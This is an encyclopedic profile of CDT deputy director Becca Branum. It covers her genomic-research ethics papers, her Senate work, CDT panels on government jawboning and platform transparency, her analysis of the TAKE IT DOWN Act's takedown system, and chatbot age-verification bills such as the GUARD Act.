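# Becca Branum: career and public work to deputy director of CDT's Free Expression Project

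## Education, genomics policy research and the US Senate, to 2024

Becca Branum is a US lawyer and the deputy director of the Free Expression Project, the online speech team at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, founded in 1994, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Center for Democracy and Technology*. It presses lawmakers, courts and technology companies to protect civil rights and civil liberties. Much of the team's work is based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, including the right to receive information.

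Branum came to CDT in 2024 from the US Senate. Branum's earliest work on record was on the ethics of genetic research. It produced two long papers, which make it the best documented part of Branum's career before CDT.

### Education and first posts

The outline of Branum's career comes from a short biography that appears in almost the same words on three pages titled *Becca Branum*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the technology policy think tank ITIF and Tech Policy Press. The similar wording suggests a common source, so the pages do not independently confirm each other.

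According to that account, Branum graduated from Boston University and the University of Minnesota Law School, and began work at a University of Minnesota body called the Consortium on Law and Values in Health, Environment & the Life Sciences. The work there concerned the legal and ethical side of emerging technologies. The biography then lists a law clerkship with a Senate subcommittee and a post as senior counsel in the Senate. It gives no dates for any of these and no field of study at Boston University.

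Two 2015 papers, *Returning a Research Participant's Genomic Results to Relatives* (Wolf, Branum and colleagues) and *International Policies on Sharing Genomic Research Results with Relatives* (Branum and Wolf), carry the same author note. It describes Rebecca Branum, J.D. (the standard US law degree), as a former research associate of the Consortium who was by then policy director of the Minnesota State College Student Association. The name, law degree and Consortium post identify her as CDT's Branum.

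The biographies do not mention the student association, MSCSA, where Branum was policy director. It represents students at Minnesota's public two-year colleges, and its 2013–14 platform called for full funding of Pell Grants, the federal aid that students do not have to repay. There is no record of what Branum did in the role.

The papers came out in fall 2015, so Branum had left the Consortium by then. She did the retrieval for the second paper's legal research in 2013, presumably as a research associate. How long either job lasted is unknown.

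### May researchers tell the family?

The *Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics* published both papers in an issue on whether researchers who find a disease-causing variant in a volunteer's DNA may tell the volunteer's relatives, and whether the answer changes once the volunteer has died. The finding may matter to the volunteer's parents, siblings and children because each shares about half of the volunteer's genetic material. But the researchers promised the volunteer confidentiality, and they may never have met the family.

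US law did not clearly settle the question. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects a person's health information for 50 years after death, but it binds only certain institutions, such as health care providers and insurers, and they disagree about whether it covers research records. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, does not protect people after death because it defines a human subject as a living person. HIPAA also allows a doctor to give a patient's genetic information to a doctor treating a relative, and the patient's doctor need not agree to a request to withhold it. Mark Rothstein, a health lawyer who co-wrote the first paper with 15 others, had criticised this provision as too weak on privacy.

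An expert group funded by the National Institutes of Health wrote the first paper. Its members came from genetics, genetic counselling, biobanking, law, anthropology, psychology and bioethics, and they met repeatedly over three years. They heard outside speakers, drew on interviews and surveys from the wider project, and met four people from a Mayo Clinic research registry, including one patient with pancreatic cancer and three relatives of such patients. In November 2014 they presented their draft at a public conference and negotiated changes the next day. Branum is listed second under the paper's ordering rule, which puts the three lead investigators and the research associate first and everyone else after them in alphabetical order.

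The group concluded that researchers "may offer" results to relatives but do not have to, and that they have no duty to search a participant's data for findings that would matter only to the family. Wolf and colleagues give two main reasons. Researchers owe their duties to the people who enrol, and those duties do not automatically extend to relatives who did not. A relative also may not have inherited the participant's variant, and needs a separate test to find out. Earlier guidelines had gone further for participants themselves, saying that researchers should offer them serious and treatable findings.

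Most of the ten recommendations concern procedure. Before a study begins, researchers should tell participants how they will handle requests from relatives, ask what the participants want (including after death), and invite them to name a representative. Researchers should then generally wait for relatives to ask. A request goes to the participant or, if the participant has died or cannot decide, to the representative. For a child, the parent or guardian usually decides, giving real weight to what the child wants.

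A result also has to pass five tests before it can go to a relative:

- The laboratory finding is valid.
- It shows an established and substantial risk of a serious condition in the participant, with significant implications for the relative's health.
- The relative stands to gain on balance, because there is something to be done about the variant.
- The law allows the disclosure.
- The relative agrees to hear it.

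The group split on one question, whether researchers may initiate contact with a relative when the participant or the representative refuses. A majority held that they may, after an ethics consultation, if the variant is highly dangerous, something can be done about it, the relative probably carries it, and telling the relative is very likely to avert imminent harm. A minority held that the refusal should stand even then. Wolf and colleagues do not name who took which side, so Branum's position is unknown.

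### A worked case

Mayo Clinic's press release *Guidelines on Sharing Individual Genomic Research Findings with Family* called the recommendations the first consensus guidelines on the subject. It gave the example of a cancer research participant who dies, leaving researchers unsure whether they can approach the family.

Suppose a woman gives blood to a cancer study and later dies. The researchers find that she carried one copy of a variant that sharply raises the risk of a cancer that screening can catch early. Her adult son writes to ask whether they found anything he should know about. If she inherited the variant, he has a 50% chance of carrying it.

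The researchers may ask the son what he is looking for and why, and then refer him to his mother's representative, who may be the executor of her will. If they never asked her to name anyone, they can take ethics advice and turn to her next of kin or a trusted relative. The representative checks whether she agreed to or forbade sharing while she was alive, and has a strong reason to follow her decision. If she never spoke about it, the representative weighs her privacy against her son's need.

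The son has a real need here. The finding appears to meet the health criteria, and he has asked for it. If the laboratory work is sound and the law permits disclosure, the representative can agree to let him have the result. He then takes his own test, because he had an even chance of inheriting the variant and his mother's result cannot show whether he did.

If the son never writes, the researchers stay silent by default, and he may never learn of the risk. They could approach him only under the exception for imminent harm, and a variant that raises the risk of cancer over several decades is hard to call imminent. The case for contacting him would be much stronger if his mother already had symptoms of a fast-moving inherited disease at his age. The guidelines therefore give much more protection to relatives who think to ask than to those who don't. Wolf and colleagues defend that choice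 partly on the grounds that active outreach would take time and money away from research. They also expect cheaper sequencing to let relatives find out for themselves.

### Ten countries' rules

The second paper has only two authors, and Branum's part in it is clearer. It covers how other countries handle the same problem, drawing on a US government compilation of more than 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines on human research from 104 countries. Branum retrieved the entries for 49 highly developed countries whose own authorities had verified them, and found 29 with texts in English. Ten of those had rules relevant to relatives' access to genetic results. The authors checked the 2013 texts against the 2014 edition before publishing.

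| Country | When relatives may learn a result without the participant's consent | Rule for after death |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Risk of serious illness with treatment available or pending, if an ethics committee approves | None found |
| Austria | "Exceptional cases", with no definition | None found |
| Canada | Exceptional circumstances, such as a serious condition that doctors can prevent or treat | None found |
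| France | Never | None found |
| Israel | An ethics committee finds disclosure necessary for the relative's health; the result goes from one practitioner to another | None found |
| Japan | Likely serious impact on relatives' lives and an effective treatment, after ethics review | The institution's director decides, after ethics review |
| New Zealand | Unclear; researchers must seek consent | Researchers set a procedure in advance |
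| Singapore | Possibly where the law imposes a duty to warn | None found |
| Sweden | Never without authority | None found |
| United Kingdom | The rule covers only research on the dead | Researchers arrange to report findings to relatives who want them |

Branum and Wolf count eight of the ten countries as allowing disclosure without the participant's consent in some circumstances. That count is generous, because their own summary marks Austria and New Zealand as ambiguous, and the British text concerns research after death, which relatives themselves can authorise. The firmer finding is that Australia, Canada, Israel and Japan all set conditions for disclosure that depend at least partly on whether anything can be done about the illness.

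Unlike the others, Australia's rule requires researchers to warn people before they enrol that a relative may learn of a serious, treatable risk even if the participant objects. Anyone who dislikes that can decline to join the study. Israel intervenes most in family matters. Its ethics committee can override a refusal if it judges that the benefit to the relative outweighs the harm to the participant, or that the participant's reasons are unreasonable.

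The paper found that only Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom addressed sharing results with relatives after death. All three set procedures but did not specify which results a relative should receive. Branum and Wolf acknowledge that their method may have missed rules elsewhere because it excluded court decisions, texts not in English and anything outside the compilation. In a note, they cite French case law on relatives' access to medical records after death, which the table above does not include.

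The paper also takes positions on US policy, which are the closest thing to a statement of Branum's views from the period, though Wolf shares them. Branum and Wolf argue that consent forms should tell volunteers what relatives may learn, and should ask separately about sharing before and after death. They think confidentiality should be the default. For exceptions, they prefer a 1998 statement by the American Society of Human Genetics to the looser federal rules under HIPAA, which depend mainly on who is asking and in what role, regardless of how severe the disease is. The 1998 statement allows disclosure only if efforts to persuade the patient to disclose have failed, the harm is likely, serious and foreseeable, the relative at risk is identifiable, and prevention, treatment or early monitoring can help.

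Branum and Wolf also distinguish between sharing a result when nobody can ask the participant and sharing it after the participant has said no. They found that none of the laws and policies spelled out this distinction, though Japan's came close. A person may refuse for reasons researchers would have no way of knowing, such as a secret adoption or a child whose legal father is not the biological one. They would therefore respect a refusal even after death, except in the most severe cases where disclosure is highly likely to avert harm.

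### The Senate

Much less is known about Branum's work in the Senate. The biography lists a post as law clerk for the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, part of the committee that handles much of the Senate's legislation on courts and civil liberties. Congressional committees commonly give this title, which is unrelated to judicial clerkships, to law students and recent graduates who do legal research for committee staff. The biography dates the post only as "previously", so Branum could have held it during law school or soon after.

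Branum's later post was senior counsel in the US Senate. Senior counsels are experienced staff lawyers who typically draft bills, prepare hearings and advise on the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page and the others place the job before the move to CDT, which would put it between 2015, when Branum was in the student association, and 2024. They name no senator or committee, and the title does not show which kind of office employed Branum, because senators' own offices and Senate committees both have senior counsels. There is also no basis for connecting Branum with a particular bill or hearing.

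Searches under Branum's name found no official Senate record of either post. They did not cover the Senate's payroll reports or the *Congressional Directory*, where the missing office and dates are most likely to appear.

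## Joining CDT in 2024 and the work of a deputy director

CDT's annual report for 2024 lists Branum among that year's new staff as deputy director of the Free Expression Project, so CDT hired her directly into the post. The month she joined is unknown, but she was there by 16 September 2024, when CDT's president, Alexandra Givens, announced at the opening of CDT's annual conference, *Future of Speech Online*, that Branum would lead a panel the next day. Branum's speaker biography for the conference already gave her title as deputy director.

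She still held the post in June 2026, when ITIF listed her under that title for a panel on children and chatbots. No later dated source shows whether she still held it in late 2026.

### The Free Expression Project

The project tries to shape law and policy so that they protect what people say and read online, in the United States and abroad. Stand Together Trust's *Emma Llansó*, a biography of an earlier director, gives the main methods as lobbying on legislation and filing amicus briefs, in which someone who is not a party to a lawsuit offers the court arguments or information. (Stand Together Trust is a philanthropic organisation that hosts the annual conference with CDT.)

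Much of this work concerns intermediary liability, or when a website is legally responsible for what its users post. In the US, a 1996 law, Section 230, protects websites from most such claims. CDT defends the law for the sake of users, while critics call it a gift to large technology companies. Stand Together Trust set out the reasoning for CDT's position in its agenda for the 2025 conference: if a platform could be sued over its users' posts, it would avoid hosting anything controversial, and debate would shrink to the safest topics.

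Kate Ruane has been the project's director for at least most of Branum's time there. Givens introduced her as director in September 2024, and Stand Together Trust's *Kate Ruane*, a speaker page for the October 2025 conference, gives the same title. According to the Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Kate Ruane*, she came to CDT from PEN America, a writers' organisation, where she ran the US free expression programmes. The team appears to be small. An undated CDT staff list includes the project's name in only three job titles: director, deputy director and policy analyst.

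At least one other person, the lawyer Caitlin Vogus, has been deputy director. Vogus came to the job from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, where Vogus ran the amicus practice, according to Stand Together Trust's *Caitlin Vogus*. Vogus later left CDT for another press freedom group, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Caitlin Vogus*. It is unclear when Vogus left, or whether anyone else held the post before Branum.

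Before becoming a deputy director, Vogus had spent years working on the rights of journalists. FOSI's *Caitlin Vogus* describes her particular interest at CDT in getting researchers access to platforms' data. Branum came to the role from the Senate, and no record from before 2024 shows her working specifically on speech law.

### What CDT asks of a deputy director

The fullest description of the job is *Deputy Director, Free Expression Project*, an undated advertisement from the Center for Democracy & Technology. It lists generative AI among the project's topics, which suggests that CDT wrote it in 2023 or later, once ChatGPT had made the term familiar. The advertisement may have been for the vacancy Branum filled or for another one. Either way, it describes what CDT wanted from the role and doesn't prove what Branum has done in it.

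The deputy director leads the project's work on particular topics, which involves developing CDT's position on each, planning how to advocate for it, and coordinating with CDT's other teams and outside allies. The deputy and the director set the project's overall strategy together, including its short-term and long-term goals. The deputy therefore has real influence over what CDT argues, though it is unclear from the job advertisement who decides when the two disagree.

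Much of the deputy director's job is writing. CDT expects blog posts, white papers, bill analyses and amicus briefs, along with the research to support them. The deputy also meets technology companies to recommend better practices, coordinates meetings of CDT's Free Speech Working Group as part of its outreach to partners, speaks in public and gives press interviews.

The team is small but covers many subjects, including content moderation (how platforms decide what to remove or restrict), disinformation, hate speech, terrorist propaganda and online child safety. It also covers subjects that other CDT teams work on, such as encryption, surveillance and privacy. CDT works on these subjects in the US and the European Union.

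CDT wanted someone with an advanced degree and at least five years in legal or policy work on free expression, civil liberties, information policy or technology. It also wanted expertise in at least one specialist area, such as First Amendment law or Section 230, and ideally experience of advocacy before Congress, government agencies or the courts. Branum's law degree and Senate experience fit much of what CDT wanted, but it is unknown which specialist area she offered. The job paid $90,000 to $135,000 and was based in Washington, with a target of three days a week in the office.

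### The 2024 panel on government pressure and elections

Branum's best documented appearance in her first year at CDT was on 17 September 2024, when she moderated a panel on recent court decisions. It was the second day of CDT's *Future of Speech Online* (2024), a conference about AI, elections and speech held seven weeks before the US presidential election. Ruane had moderated a panel the day before. CDT's transcript comes from rough live captions, so the speakers' exact wording is uncertain.

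Branum opened with *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about "jawboning", or informal government pressure on private companies to suppress speech. Officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly contacted social media companies about false claims on elections and COVID-19. Two states and five social media users sued, arguing that this was censorship. The Court ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had broken the law.

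Branum said the case still raised important questions about censorship, the fight against misinformation and people's right to get information. She asked the three panellists how the ruling and the backlash in Congress against work on misinformation would affect efforts to improve public debate before the election.

Lee Rowland, executive director of the National Coalition Against Censorship, was the most critical of the ruling. Courts distinguish between officials who coerce a company, which the First Amendment forbids, and officials who merely persuade it. Rowland argued that this test does not cover companies that are glad to help. If officials ask a friendly platform to remove lawful posts and it agrees, the platform has no complaint, and under *Murthy* the people who wrote the posts may have no way to sue. The result could also change with each election, because different companies are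 friendly with different administrations.

David Brody, who led the digital justice work of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, disputed Rowland's reading of the facts, pointing out that platforms had sometimes refused the government's requests because the posts did not break their rules. He saw nothing unconstitutional in officials reporting violations of a platform's rules, as any user can. He also stressed that platforms' inaction hurts Black voters, other voters of colour and people who speak languages other than English, because false claims about voting have disproportionately targeted them.

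Alexander Abdo, a litigator at the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the Court had reached the right result. The First Amendment also protects a platform's right to agree with the government, so a rule against all cooperation would restrict the platform's own speech. Abdo compared such cooperation to a newspaper's response when an official calls to complain about a misquotation. The *New York Times* is free to print a correction, and few people would call that censorship. Social media differs mainly because a few very large companies control so much of public debate, depend on the government's goodwill and care little about any single post. Abdo therefore saw the concentration of power as the underlying problem and doubted that jawboning law could fix it.

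But Abdo shared Rowland's worry that the ruling could leave real victims without a remedy. If officials did force a platform to delete someone's posts and the case reached court years later, an order against future pressure might be useless because the officials and the platform's policies would have changed. The court also couldn't simply order the platform to restore the posts, since the platform has its own right to choose what it carries. Money damages would help, but the Supreme Court has made them hard to win for violations of constitutional rights.

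The panel also disagreed about secrecy. Rowland praised new FBI guidance in which the bureau promised to make its requests to platforms open and voluntary. Brody replied that some exchanges have to stay confidential because publicising a threat against an election worker, for instance, could put the worker in more danger. This objection seems strong against a rule that every contact must be public, but weaker against disclosing requests to remove ordinary political posts, which were Rowland's main concern.

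### Can the law make platforms explain themselves?

Branum then discussed two recent rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court had ruled against parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. The other ruling concerned a California law on the design of online services that children use.

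Branum told the panel that CDT cares a lot about transparency and often thinks of "transparency and sunlight as the best disinfectant". She noted that the Supreme Court had upheld various disclosure requirements in cases about political speech, and asked how far those precedents should apply to platforms. Her question contains the start of an argument for platform disclosure laws: if government can require disclosure around political speech, which the Constitution protects most strongly, it might be able to require some from platforms too. Branum did not say whether she accepted that argument, and none of the panellists took it up.

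They focused on commercial speech, where the government has more freedom to require disclosures, such as the facts on a food label. Brody thought the Ninth Circuit had mostly reached the right results but had defined commercial speech too narrowly. The same reasoning could threaten privacy laws, financial reporting rules and proposals to make companies test AI systems for bias and publish the findings.

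Rowland saw little danger of that. The California reporting law singled out categories of mostly lawful speech, and Rowland compared it to making newspapers explain to the government how they choose their opinion articles. Abdo found the court's reasoning too broad but thought better laws could survive it. Abdo preferred laws that give independent researchers access to platforms' data, because the public would learn more from that data than from companies' explanations of their own policies.

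As moderator, Branum chose the cases and questions and left most of the arguing to the guests. The session is good evidence of the issues she was handling within months of joining CDT, but much weaker evidence of her own views, particularly on *Murthy*, where she set out the dispute without taking a side.

### The 2025 conference

At the next conference, on 28 and 29 October 2025, jawboning was the theme of the whole event. Stand Together Trust's *The Future of Speech Online 2025* (2025) describes government pressure on private speech as an old practice that the Trump administration was taking to "new and dangerous heights", in universities and newsrooms as well as online. The organisers wanted to reduce improper pressure while preserving essential communication between officials and platforms, a balance close to the one Brody had defended a year earlier.

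Branum was one of six people listed for a session on the first day, Stand Together Trust's *AI and the Future of Jawboning* (2025). The others included Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, and Miranda Bogen, who led CDT's work on AI governance. The listing does not name a moderator, so Branum may have moderated the discussion or argued her own position.

The session applied the older question about social media to companies that make AI systems. Its description contrasts two administrations. The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI safety but also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. The Trump administration issued an order against what it called "woke AI", which restricted what the government could buy. A company that changes its chatbot's answers after such a move may have done so freely, or because it fears losing government business. The 2024 panel had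 disagreed over the same problem of telling persuasion from coercion.

### Public work and testimony

Speaking and writing are the duties most visible in Branum's public record. Besides the two conferences, she took part in ITIF's 2026 panel on chatbots. She has contributor pages at Tech Policy Press and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and her published work includes a 2025 article on intimate images shared without consent.

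The job also involves meetings with companies and allied groups, which usually take place in private. CDT issues many of its positions in its own name, so a position that Branum largely wrote might not name her, and CDT's view on a subject is not necessarily hers.

Legislatures usually publish the names of witnesses, but a web search found no testimony by Branum to Congress, a state legislature or a government agency, and her biographies mention none. The search did not cover the separate records of state legislatures and agencies, so it may have missed testimony she gave there. In its advertisement, CDT asks for experience of advocacy before Congress but does not list testifying among the deputy director's duties.

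## 2025: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and political speech by online creators

Branum's most detailed public arguments in 2025 were about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against the nonconsensual distribution of intimate imagery (NDII, which many sources call NCII). The term covers nude or sexual pictures of a person, real or AI-generated, shared without that person's consent. While the Act was still a bill, Branum criticised the provision requiring platforms to remove such images. Once it was law, she turned to how platforms should carry it out.

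### How the Act works

The push for the law followed a case in October 2023, when classmates used "nudify" tools to make fake nudes of two high school students from photos on the students' social media profiles. Law professor Jess Miers recounts this history and examines the bill's text in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a critical guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

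One part of the Act makes NDII a federal crime, and it took effect at once. If the image is real and shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online
- the person in it had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
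- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

For a fake, which it calls a "digital forgery", the Act replaces the privacy test with a test of whether the person consented to publication. The fake must also be good enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish an image can also be a crime.

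The other part sets up a notice and takedown system, in which a platform must remove material after receiving a complaint that meets set conditions. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. Email services, internet access providers and sites where users' posts are incidental are exempt. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to get ready. The process runs as follows:

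1. The person in the image, or someone acting for that person, sends a request. It needs a signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details.
2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image.
3. In the same 48 hours it must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.
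4. If the platform fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice. The law firm Wiley, in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, put the potential civil penalties at up to about $53,000.

The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but it gives the person who posted the image no chance to dispute the removal request.

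### Branum's position before the signing

CDT opposed the takedown system in a February 2025 letter to the Senate, which it signed with 11 other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The groups called the system "likely unconstitutional" because it lacked the criminal provisions' exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern, according to Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns*. EFF later wrote that the groups had asked for several changes and that Congress passed the bill without them.

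Elizabeth Nolan Brown quoted the letter in the magazine *Reason* that April. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, she attributes the words to the whole group and does not mention Branum. Branum may well have worked on the letter, since she and Tom Bowman wrote a CDT post about the changes civil society groups wanted, but the quotation is not evidence of her personal view.

A better source is a Lawfare podcast of 6 May 2025, *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*, in which the researcher Renée DiResta interviewed Branum, Mary Anne Franks and Adam Conner. Franks is a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for over a decade for a federal criminal law of this kind. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank that had welcomed the bill's "targeted approach" in supporters' statements from the Office of Senator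 Capito (2024). The transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors.

Branum often spoke for CDT in the discussion, but she said she had also wanted "on a personal level" to be able to support the takedown provisions, because platforms don't always respond to victims in time and a right to demand removal would be "extraordinarily powerful". She did not object to the removal of NDII, but she worried that other content might be removed along with it.

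She gave two reasons to expect mistakes. First, the bill doesn't require platforms to handle reports competently, for instance by checking that a reported picture contains nudity and isn't just one that somebody finds unflattering. Second, platforms have little financial reason to check, because a single post earns almost nothing and leaving it up risks a case from the FTC. Platforms therefore have a reason to delete reported posts even if nobody there wants to censor them.

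Franks was harsher, calling the takedown provision a "poison pill", predicting that false complaints would overwhelm the real ones, and hoping that technology companies would ask a court to block it. Franks thought the criminal provisions were mostly good, apart from a badly worded exception that could protect an abuser who appears in the picture with the victim. Branum agreed with much of the criticism of the drafting. Franks wanted the takedown provision gone, but Branum believed Congress could have written a takedown system that was constitutional and protected privacy.

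A week earlier, Slade Bond, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, had defended the bill in *Why Congress Is On Sound Legal Footing* (2025). Bond argued that the First Amendment does not protect the images the bill targets, and that even if it did, the bill would survive strict scrutiny because it is narrow and serves a compelling interest in privacy and safety. Bond also rejected the claim that the takedown provision reaches further than the criminal provision. Both use a 2022 law's definition of "intimate visual depiction", and Bond took that law's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern to carry over with the definition.

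It is unclear whether the crime's limits on public concern and voluntary exposure also apply to takedown requests. According to Miers, the borrowed definition describes body parts and sexual acts, and those limits are separate elements of the crime. If that is right, a newsworthy nude image could be legal to publish and still subject to a takedown request. Even on Bond's reading, a platform would have to decide within 48 hours whether an exception applied, and Branum's point about incentives would still apply.

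DiResta thought the Act would do more good than harm. Conner expected it to get some NDII removed, especially from smaller sites, and said that many victims want an image gone more than a prosecution. Branum called the bill "a bit of a heartbreaker". She said it might not be a net benefit in its current form, and that she would work with platforms, the FTC and the courts to make it one. She also feared that Congress would copy the model for other kinds of content, where people disagree much more about what is harmful and platforms would find the harmful material even harder to identify.

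### What Branum asked of platforms

Three months after the signing, Branum (2025) set out what that work might involve in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, a Tech Policy Press article addressed mainly to companies. The article says little about whether the Act is constitutional. It argues that the Act's vague requirements leave platforms a choice between doing the minimum and building something that works for victims.

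Much of the article draws on CDT research into how platforms take reports of NDII. Branum co-wrote a CDT guide on the subject, *Rapid Response*, with Mi Yeon Kim, through a working group on intimate images made up of companies and advocates. The guide is probably the "recent CDT report" that the article cites. The research found reporting processes that were opaque, inconsistent and hard to use. Platforms often put their NDII rules in long legal documents, and some accept reports only from people with an account. On sites that check ages, victims may have to hand over sensitive personal information before they can report anything.

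Branum's proposals follow from those findings:

- **Plain policies.** Platforms should state clearly, everywhere the rule appears, that they ban both real and AI-generated intimate images shared without consent.
- **Reporting without an account.** Victims should have several accessible ways to report.
- **No need to view the image again.** A report button beside the image is good practice, but there should be another route for people who can't bear to go back to it.
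- **Support.** Platforms should direct victims to helplines, legal aid and tools that may prevent further abuse, ideally straight after they submit a report.
- **Transparency.** Companies should say more about how they respond to complaints, and use the data to make fewer mistakes.
- **Protection for lawful images.** Branum warned that people abuse takedown systems. She asked for processes that remove NDII and leave consensual and lawful content up.

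*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), an interview study with 13 victims, reports complaints that closely match CDT's. It found the reporting processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective", though a sample this small cannot show how common such experiences are.

### A true request and a false one

Suppose a woman learns from a friend that her former partner has posted a nude photo of her on a forum. On the kind of site Branum criticised, she might have to search the terms of service, open an account, show an identity document, find the photo and press the button next to it. With Branum's changes, she would read a plain policy, open a form without an account and paste in her friend's link without clicking on it. She would sign the form, state that she did not consent and give an email address. The forum would check the photo, delete it and any known copies, tell her it had done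 so and give her a helpline number. The 48-hour deadline starts only when the forum has a valid request, so saving time before then may matter as much as the deadline.

Suppose a man who sells nude photos of himself posts one on the same forum. A stranger who wants pornography off the internet sends a removal request in his name, with a made-up email address. The request contains the same four items as the woman's. A moderator sees a nude man in the photo and cannot tell from the form who sent the request. The forum can investigate, or it can delete the photo and be safe from the FTC. If it deletes the photo, the man loses a lawful post, and the Act gives him no way to get it back.

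Branum's proposals help the woman at every stage, but they do much less for the man. Letting people report without an account makes the stranger's lie slightly easier. Published data might eventually expose someone who sends hundreds of false requests, though not in time to save this photo. In the article, she asks platforms to preserve lawful content but doesn't explain how they should tell the two requests apart or mention an appeal. Her call for care would solve the easier case of a false request against a photo of a fully clothed politician, which a careful moderator would quickly reject.

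An appeal, which seems the obvious remedy, can harm the woman. If the forum asks whoever posted her photo to respond, it alerts her former partner, who can claim that she agreed. In The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Minhua Li suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out an appeal to spare victims further harm. Requiring stricter proof of identity deters genuine victims too, as Conner pointed out on the Lawfare podcast.

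The forum could serve both people better by hiding a reported photo at once, checking the request, and then deleting or restoring the photo. The woman would get relief within minutes, and the man's photo would be hidden for a few days. Large platforms tend instead to keep flagged images visible while they verify a report, according to a 2026 study of reporting systems by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Restoring a photo would still be risky, since the FTC could act if the forum restored the wrong one.

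Because of that risk, some critics think good practice cannot repair the system. Goldman, who added comments to Miers's post, lists what a platform would have to establish within 48 hours: where the image is, who is in it, whether that person sent the request, whether they consented, whether the First Amendment protects the image, and the same for each copy. Goldman expects platforms to skip these checks and delete the image. Unlike the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law behind most copyright takedowns, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make people declare under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to complain, allow lawsuits over false notices, or encourage platforms to restore material when the uploader objects.

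The first two safeguards may not help much. Goldman knows of no perjury prosecution over a copyright notice and calls the right to sue over false notices "a complete failure". For the man in the example, the lack of a way to get removed content restored is a more serious problem. Branum's approach would allow platforms to offer one voluntarily, but smaller sites with few moderators have less money for this than larger platforms and more reason to fear an investigation.

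Miers also raises the problem of encrypted private messages, which no reporting form can fix. The Act does not exempt private messaging, and a service with end-to-end encryption cannot see the images its users send, so it may be unable to comply with a request without weakening the encryption. Branum's article does not discuss this.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen prominent technology companies to remind them of their duties. According to Wiley's alert, Ferguson told platforms to tell people whether they had removed a reported image and to explain any refusal. He also asked them to consider hashing, which gives a removed image a digital fingerprint so that a platform can recognise it if it is posted again. The explanations would give victims some of the openness Branum had asked for, though she also wanted platforms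 to be accountable to the public.

When the platform duties took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) began enforcing them and opened a website where victims can report a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for making one. A day later the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. The file name of an FTC letter template with the same date includes the word "nudify", so the recipients probably offered tools for making fake nudes. If so, the FTC seems to think the takedown rules cover AI-generated images, which Franks had doubted on the podcast.

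In September the FTC was still encouraging complaints. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims what to do if a platform neither removes the images nor replies within 48 hours. A news search found no FTC case against a platform under the Act, though one may exist.

So far, the FTC has mostly used letters and publicity, which don't show how many victims got images removed in time or how many lawful images platforms deleted by mistake. Better disclosure by platforms could provide both figures, but the Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* (2026) found that most are not transparent about what they remove. That finding supports Branum's case for more openness. Without such disclosure, there is no public test of her central prediction from May 2025 that the Act would sweep in lawful speech.

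Another CDT report, *Architects of Online Influence* (November 2025), examined creators' political speech and found that voters often cannot tell who pays influencers for political posts. Neither CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging* nor CDT's email about the research (2025) names the report's authors, and nothing else links it to Branum.

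## 2026: AI chatbots, minors and the First Amendment

By 2026 Branum was applying her free speech arguments to AI chatbots, especially to bills that would keep minors away from some of them. Her fullest known statement came on 16 June 2026, at an online panel run by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's event page, *How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans* (2026), confirms the topic and speakers. The main source for her remarks is a summary, not a transcript, by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet.

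As the title suggests, the panel leaned against a ban. The other panellists came from the Future of Privacy Forum and from two think tanks that generally favour light regulation, the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. ITIF listed nobody from the groups campaigning for a ban, so the best arguments for one come from outside the event.

### What the GUARD Act would do

Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *GUARD Act* in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties. The bill would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions, even with a parent's consent. It defines AI companions as chatbots that simulate a relationship or an emotional exchange with the user.

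The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and reported a rewritten text on 11 May. The original would have made people open an account and prove their age before using almost any AI chatbot. The new text requires this only for AI companions, though some descriptions of the bill still give the older rule.

A company that offers an AI companion would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. To get back in, a user would have to prove they were an adult. They could use an identity document, or age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store that was based on a verified document. The company could also use another "commercially reasonable method", but asking for a birth date would not be enough. It would have to repeat the checks periodically.

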